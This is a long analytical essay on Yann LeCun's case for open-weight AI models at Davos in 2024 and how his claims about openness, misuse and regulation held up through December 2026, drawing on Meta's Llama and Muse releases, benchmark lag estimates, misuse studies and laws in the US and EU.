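In support of the second claim, Ng said that in many hours of conversation about regulation he had heard only one person bring up human extinction, and the talk soon turned to something else. He was cautiously optimistic that the fear was fading. His sample is a poor one, because people who know that he considers extinction overwhelmingly unlikely may not raise it with him. Ng also spoke at the Imagination in Action event where Tegmark, Russell and Leahy discussed safeguards with LeCun.

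The subject also came up on the main stage. Whiting (2024), in *From Sam Altman to António Guterres*, collected remarks by ten leaders for the Forum. Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned in his address of the "existential threat" from "the runaway development of AI without guard rails". China's premier, Li Qiang, called AI a double-edged sword that posed risks to security and ethics. Neither was necessarily thinking of extinction. Guterres also warned about inequality and asked for a systematic effort to give developing economies more access to AI, so he does not fit neatly on either side of LeCun's dispute.

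Clegg addressed the fear in his post, writing that today's tools "don't come close" to the superintelligence of science fiction and that future risks should not distract from present ones. He called openness "the best antidote" to fears about AI, partly because it lets academics and journalists check what companies claim about their models. He mentioned that Meta had submitted Llama 2 to the DEFCON hacking conference, where more than 2,500 hackers could try to break it. These arguments concern existing models, but Clegg also repeated Mark Zuckerberg's pledge that week to build general intelligence and open source it "responsibly", without explaining what would count as irresponsible.

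Attitudes toward openness had probably improved since the summer of 2023, when senators were writing angry letters to Meta. The evidence that existential risk had dropped off the agenda is much weaker.

### What the reports left out

Several articles about AI in Davos that week do not mention LeCun's argument for open models. He is not among Whiting's ten leaders, and none of the remarks she quotes is about releasing weights. Altman says that companies must "put the technology in the hands of people", but OpenAI did this through a service it controlled. In these articles, the Swiss state secretary, Alexandre Fasel, comes closest to LeCun's argument. He launched an international network to develop and test AI models for humanitarian aid and the UN's development goals, and wanted AI solutions to be "a global public good".

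Euronews published a photograph of LeCun at the top of *Tech leaders in Davos share insights into metaverse and AI plans* (Barnes and Lahiri, 2024). The article covers staff training, virtual worlds, data protection and election misinformation, but does not report what he said about openness.

The Spanish news agency EFE (2024) reported his views at length on 18 January, covering a talk he gave with Nicola Mendelsohn, who ran Meta's global business group. The report led with his prediction that machines would become smarter than people in every field, over time or in the coming decades, without dominating humanity. It also covered his forecast about AI assistants, which is the first premise of the diversity argument, and a prototype wristband that detects muscle movements so that the wearer can type with both hands in their pockets. EFE left out the conclusion LeCun drew from that premise,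 which makes the forecast read like promotion for smart glasses. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista used the same material under a headline calling it an "unsettling prediction".

These articles are too few to show how the press as a whole treated him. Intelligent machines are easier to write headlines about than software licences, and LeCun may not have raised open source at the talk EFE attended. Organisations that had hosted or employed him gave his case for open source more prominence. The World Economic Forum's video *The Future of Advanced Technology* advertises his views on the "critical need for open-source development", and Meta published its own clip, *Yann LeCun at the World Economic Forum* (2024).

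### The TIME interview

LeCun faced the most persistent questions about misuse on 26 January, a week after the meeting ended, when Billy Perrigo interviewed him for TIME, which condensed and edited the conversation. Perrigo wrote in his newsletter that he was agnostic about existential risk, but expected things to "get weird" once companies trained systems with 10 or 100 times more computing power. He thought an AI system could be dangerous without being superintelligent, and wanted to scrutinise LeCun's position on that point.

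Perrigo asked whether Meta's policy would still be appropriate as its models approached human-level intelligence. "The first-order answer is yes," LeCun said, without explaining how he might qualify it. He had been less clear when Thompson asked much the same question, responding with a point about cultural differences.

He also gave a reason for openness that he had not used in the two Forum sessions. He said no commercial company on the West Coast could have produced Wikipedia, because it depends on contributions from everyone. He argued that AI systems will likewise need people around the world to help train or fine-tune them, and that people will not do this for a proprietary system. That last claim is doubtful, because billions of people had already contributed posts and photographs to Facebook, which is proprietary.

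Perrigo then raised the possibility that attack is easier than defence. LeCun called much of what people said about this "complete fantasy" and cited a report that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had just published. By his account, RAND had studied how much easier current systems make it for ill-intentioned people to come up with recipes for biological weapons, and "the answer is: it doesn't". He said the models only regurgitate public data, which anyone can find with Google.

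His "it doesn't" is more definite than a study of this kind can justify, because failing to detect an effect does not prove that there is none. His explanation also overlooks that even a model that invents nothing can save a novice a lot of trouble by collecting scattered information, explaining it and answering follow-up questions. The larger limitation, which he stated himself, is that the finding concerned current systems, and "future systems are a different story". The finding could support releasing Llama 2, but Perrigo had asked about future models.

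On misuse, LeCun repeated the reply he had given in Davos, that society should stay ahead of the bad guys by progressing faster. He said it would then be "my good AI against your bad AI". When Perrigo asked what would happen if someone who wanted to dominate others built that goal into an AI system, LeCun used the phrase again. He said smarter, good AI systems would take down the bad ones, and compared this to societies having police and armies.

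Perrigo pointed out that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, and that nobody would have such a monopoly in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that in the United States anyone can buy a gun. "And that's going well?" Perrigo asked. LeCun said he considered guns a much bigger danger to residents of North America than AI.

That may have been true in 2024, but the comparison still fails. Police can usually deal with an armed criminal because they have more people and better weapons. Whoever runs the good AI systems would need a similar advantage, and governments and the largest technology companies are the most likely to have one. LeCun's defence against misuse therefore depends on a concentration of power rather like the one he wanted open models to prevent.

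## How his claims have fared up to December 2026

### Meta after Zuckerberg's pledge

On 18 January 2024, two days after LeCun's panel in Davos, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta intended to build general intelligence and open-source it responsibly. For more than a year, the company's releases were consistent with that pledge. Llama 3 came out that April, and in July Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which had almost six times as many parameters as the largest Llama 2. Zuckerberg wrote that month that he expected Llama models to become "the most advanced in the industry" from 2025. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes his reasoning that in such a competitive field "open sourcing any given model isn't giving away a massive advantage".

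The forecast failed. Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025 but held back the largest, Behemoth, which was still in training. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote in a public letter that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* rightly treats this as a change of policy. Meta's next family of models, Muse, included a proprietary system, Muse Spark.

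In August 2026 Zuckerberg returned to the older theme in *The Future is for Everyone*, rejecting the view that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power". This is close to what LeCun had been saying since 2023. But much of the essay is about personal agents that Meta would run for billions of people, with free versions available. Such agents would spread access to AI but leave control with the company that owns them, as Sam Altman's free machine would have done.

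Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, under a "permissive" licence, according to *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026). On the same day, Meta promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) described as the company's most advanced model on the market.

By the time Meta kept that promise, it had better models. On 12 October it introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls them "our most capable models" and says they are available through the company's API and its coding product. Three days later, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, stating in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that "we want everyone to have access to the best models". Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes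 up the frontiers, open and closed*, describes the Wonder models as closed and thinks Muse Spark Open is most likely version 1.2 with extra safety training, released after version 1.3. Meta's best models are therefore no longer open, although it remains one of the main American publishers of weights.

The licence is also no closer to the standard definition of open source than Llama 2's was. As Lambert summarises it, a company that earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement to deploy the model. Products must display "Built with Muse", users must follow an acceptable use policy, and the conditions also cover the model's output. Lambert expects many people to ignore these terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

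Meta has become more specific about what "responsibly" means. LeCun named no threshold for release at Davos, but Meta says that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds its safety framework sets for release, which implies that some models could fail them. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that an independent board would have the power to approve such criteria.

### LeCun after Meta

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which hopes to learn world models from video. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported that he left partly because Meta had decided to concentrate on language models and spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres for them. LeCun said his view that such models were not the path to human-level AI had made him unpopular at Meta. Nothing in Kahn's account suggests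 that he resigned over openness, although the timing could give that impression.

In January 2025, as that year's Davos meeting was ending, LeCun applied his case for openness to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose open-weight reasoning model R1 had startled the American industry. He wrote on social media that people who saw China overtaking the United States were misreading the event, and that open models were overtaking proprietary ones. At Davos in January 2026, he spoke about the limits of language models in a talk at AI House that Kahn covered. "The AI industry is completely LLM-pilled," he said.

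AI-RADAR's *LeCun and the Rise of Chinese Open Source Models* also credits him with saying in Davos that the best open models come from China, not the West, and that limiting access could slow Western development. The item is a short second-hand summary that gives no year. R1 came out on the opening day of the 2025 meeting, so the remark could date from either year. The ranking was accurate in 2026, whenever he made the remark.

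### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) offers a way to test LeCun's more triumphant statements. It defines the lag of each major open-weight release as the number of days between a publicly available proprietary model first scoring at least as well on the same index and the open model's weights becoming public. Llama 3.1 405B lagged by 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 by 130, so R1 was catching up with closed models rather than overtaking them. In 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 lagged by 95 days, and its Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were published on 4 November, lagged by 64.

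The lag keeps growing until someone releases a better open model. By 3 December, the leading open-weight model was still Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. It scored 337, compared with 368 for the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The leading American open model was Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, which scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

Other measurements are less favourable to open models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that they have lagged closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of about four to six months where the test questions are public, but eight to ten where they are private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably the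 better guide to how open models compare on unfamiliar work. Closed laboratories may also have stronger unreleased models, which none of these comparisons can include.

On any of these figures, LeCun was wrong to predict in autumn 2023 that open models would "soon become unbeatable", though an advantage that lasts a few months is hard to describe as control of the technology. He was much closer to the truth when he said that OpenAI had no monopoly on good ideas. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) noted that Moonshot's new model scored behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one index, and above other models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

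LeCun argued from history that common platforms end up open source. Almost three years later, Meta has joined the other leading American companies in selling access to its best models. Alibaba, whose Qwen models had been among the most widely used open models, launched Qwen3-Max in September 2025 without releasing its weights. Companies seem to open their models when they are behind and want developers to adopt them, and to become more cautious as they catch up. That pattern fits Meta in 2023 and in 2026, though the cases are few and each company had other reasons. If the pattern continued, good open models would keep appearing, but the best model would never be open.

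The speed argument is harder to test, because nobody can observe how AI would have progressed with less sharing. The short lag suggests that methods spread quickly, but some of what spreads comes from closed models through distillation, in which developers train one model on the output of a stronger one. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from its own Muse Spark, and in 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek of distilling Anthropic's models. Zuckerberg defended the practice in his essay, writing that "you can learn from anything you can observe". To the extent that open developers rely on distillation, their progress depends on somebody else's closed model. LeCun had complained of nearly the reverse, that OpenAI was profiting from open research.

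### Who builds on the open models

The diversity argument requires open models to be good enough to build on, though not the best in the world, and to come from more than one place. Open models had largely met the first condition by late 2026. A growing number of companies were then buying computing services to run and adapt them, and Lambert wrote that open-weight models could at last do the work of agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

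The supply of open models is less varied than LeCun would have wanted. Lambert wrote on 17 October that, without new models from Meta and the American start-up Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Reflection and Mistral had announced scores for their models, but Meta published its weights first, and Mistral had not yet released the weights of its model, Large 4, when Lambert wrote. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December, which left the Chinese and American open-weight leaders about three months apart by Raschka's measure. Western users therefore have a real choice again, and Lambert finds that they adopt Western open models far more readily than Chinese ones of similar size and performance.

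Groups do adapt shared models to their own languages, much as LeCun said they would. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has built its SEA-LION models for the languages of South-East Asia on open weights from Meta, Google and Alibaba, and has changed suppliers when a better base appeared. The weakness of relying on such bases is that a supplier can stop publishing its best work at any time, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max.

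Switzerland's two federal technology institutes and its national supercomputing centre trained a model called Apertus from scratch. They released it in September 2025 with its weights and training data, which covered more than 1,000 languages. Apertus is smaller than the leading models and cannot match them, but it shows that a wealthy country can pay for a public model of moderate size. LeCun left out this option when he argued that the cost of training made countries dependent on open platforms.

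Eric Xing, whose university in Abu Dhabi also trains models from scratch, told a Forum panel in January 2026 that the work was "by no means easy". Yejin Choi, a computer scientist on the same panel, supported openness "for the time being" because good models take so many resources to build. She wanted countries such as Korea, where she grew up, to be able to make their own AI instead of depending on "a country or two". She makes LeCun's argument but limits it to the period when models take this much to build, which seems more careful. If training became cheap enough for everyone, diversity would no longer depend on anyone releasing their models.

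### What has been learned about misuse

LeCun responded to concerns about misuse by arguing that malicious people would get access anyway and that defenders would stay ahead by progressing faster. Five days after the 2024 meeting ended, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (2024) published a forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The centre expected AI to increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving attackers' existing techniques, and to make some attacks easier for novices.

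The forecast covered AI in general, so it cannot show how much of the threat depends on released weights. But it suggests that the answer to LeCun's 2023 question about extra harm should not depend on whether a model invents anything new, because more attacks by familiar methods are also extra harm.

At least one major open developer, Meta, appears to take the risk seriously. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people could run the model without the company's guardrails. The model card, which Lambert quotes, recommends that anyone deploying the model add guardrails suited to the use. Both measures help well-meaning developers, but a malicious user can leave out the guardrails and fine-tune away the training.

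Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, compared with an average of four months for capabilities overall. Defenders with access to the best closed models could use that time to find and fix flaws before attackers had comparable tools. If they do, "my good AI against your bad AI" may work for a while, but the good AI would be closed. Zuckerberg made a similar assumption in 2024, when he wrote that institutions with more computing power would be able to "check bad actors with less compute". Even a long lead may not be enough. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

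The evidence on biology is more favourable to LeCun. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This is a stronger test than asking people to write plans, because it includes the practical work that LeCun had said a model would not help with much.

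The trial measured help from AI in general and did not compare open models with closed ones. It used models from mid-2025. By late 2026 open-weight models had long passed that level, and the leading one matched a closed model from September 2026. The result therefore provides some support for releasing models as capable as those of mid-2025, but little evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro. A trial of this size could also miss a modest benefit, and people other than novices might misuse biology.

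Another of LeCun's reasons for not worrying about misuse has weakened more clearly. In 2024 he thought that language models could not plan and so would be of little use to a malicious person. In January 2026 he still said he could not imagine agentic systems without the ability to predict the consequences of their actions. Meta now advertises Muse Spark Open for "long-horizon tasks" and complex software engineering, and GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into working attacks. Present systems can therefore carry out long tasks, which is all that matters for misuse, though LeCun may yet be right that world models will work better.

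### Bengio's objection

Yoshua Bengio argued against unlimited release at Davos on 20 January 2026, again with Thompson as moderator. The transcript in dig.watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026) has many errors, but his reasoning is clear. He said that existing open models were "net positive", that they helped safety and democratisation, and that he too worried about concentrated power. He objected to the unlimited release of models that might come later.

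Bengio asked the audience to imagine a biologist who knows the DNA sequence of a virus that could kill half the people on the planet. The biologist obviously should not publish it, and Bengio argued that publishing a model able to generate such a sequence would be no safer. Once AI reaches that stage, he said, "we should not just give it to everyone". He proposed having a few powerful systems, with control divided so that no single government or company could dictate to the rest. He cited the European Union and nuclear weapons treaties as examples of how countries might share power in this way.

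Xing answered that the design of a nuclear bomb is also public, but a builder still needs materials and laboratories, where there are already many checks. The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports this, since instructions did not get the novices through the laboratory work. His argument applies less well to cyberattacks, which need no laboratory.

Bengio's position is easier to defend than the one LeCun attacked in 2024, because it accepts the benefits of present models and bases the decision on what a future model can do. But he did not say how anyone would recognise the dangerous level in time. Open developers are also only months behind closed ones, and a rule that bound only American companies would do little if Moonshot or Z.ai then published a comparable model. Unlike LeCun's plan, his therefore needs China's agreement.

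### What governments did

LeCun's fear that legislators would regulate open source "out of existence" has not come true. In a July 2024 report requested by Biden's executive order, the NTIA recommended against restricting the release of model weights for the time being. It wanted the government to collect and assess evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open-source and open-weight models.

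California came closest to enacting the kind of law he feared. Its legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models, which LeCun had opposed, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. A milder law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers of the most powerful models, open or closed, to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not stop them from releasing weights.

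The European AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Llama 3.1 405B is an example of an open model too large for the Act's exemption. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb comes to:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

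This is over three times the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Because this model is older, its provider has until August 2027 to comply. A company can still publish the weights, but it will struggle to reduce a risk that appears after thousands of people have downloaded them. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also exclude licences that restrict use above a certain number of users or require separate commercial terms, so licences like Llama's and Muse Spark Open's probably do not qualify for the exemption at all.

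Pressure on open models in Washington now has a different motive. In 2024 LeCun was worried about legislators who feared what AI might do, but by 2026 American companies were also arguing about which country open models should come from. The Trump administration has promised to act against Chinese companies that distil American models, and in his August essay Zuckerberg argued against "restricting access to foreign open source models".
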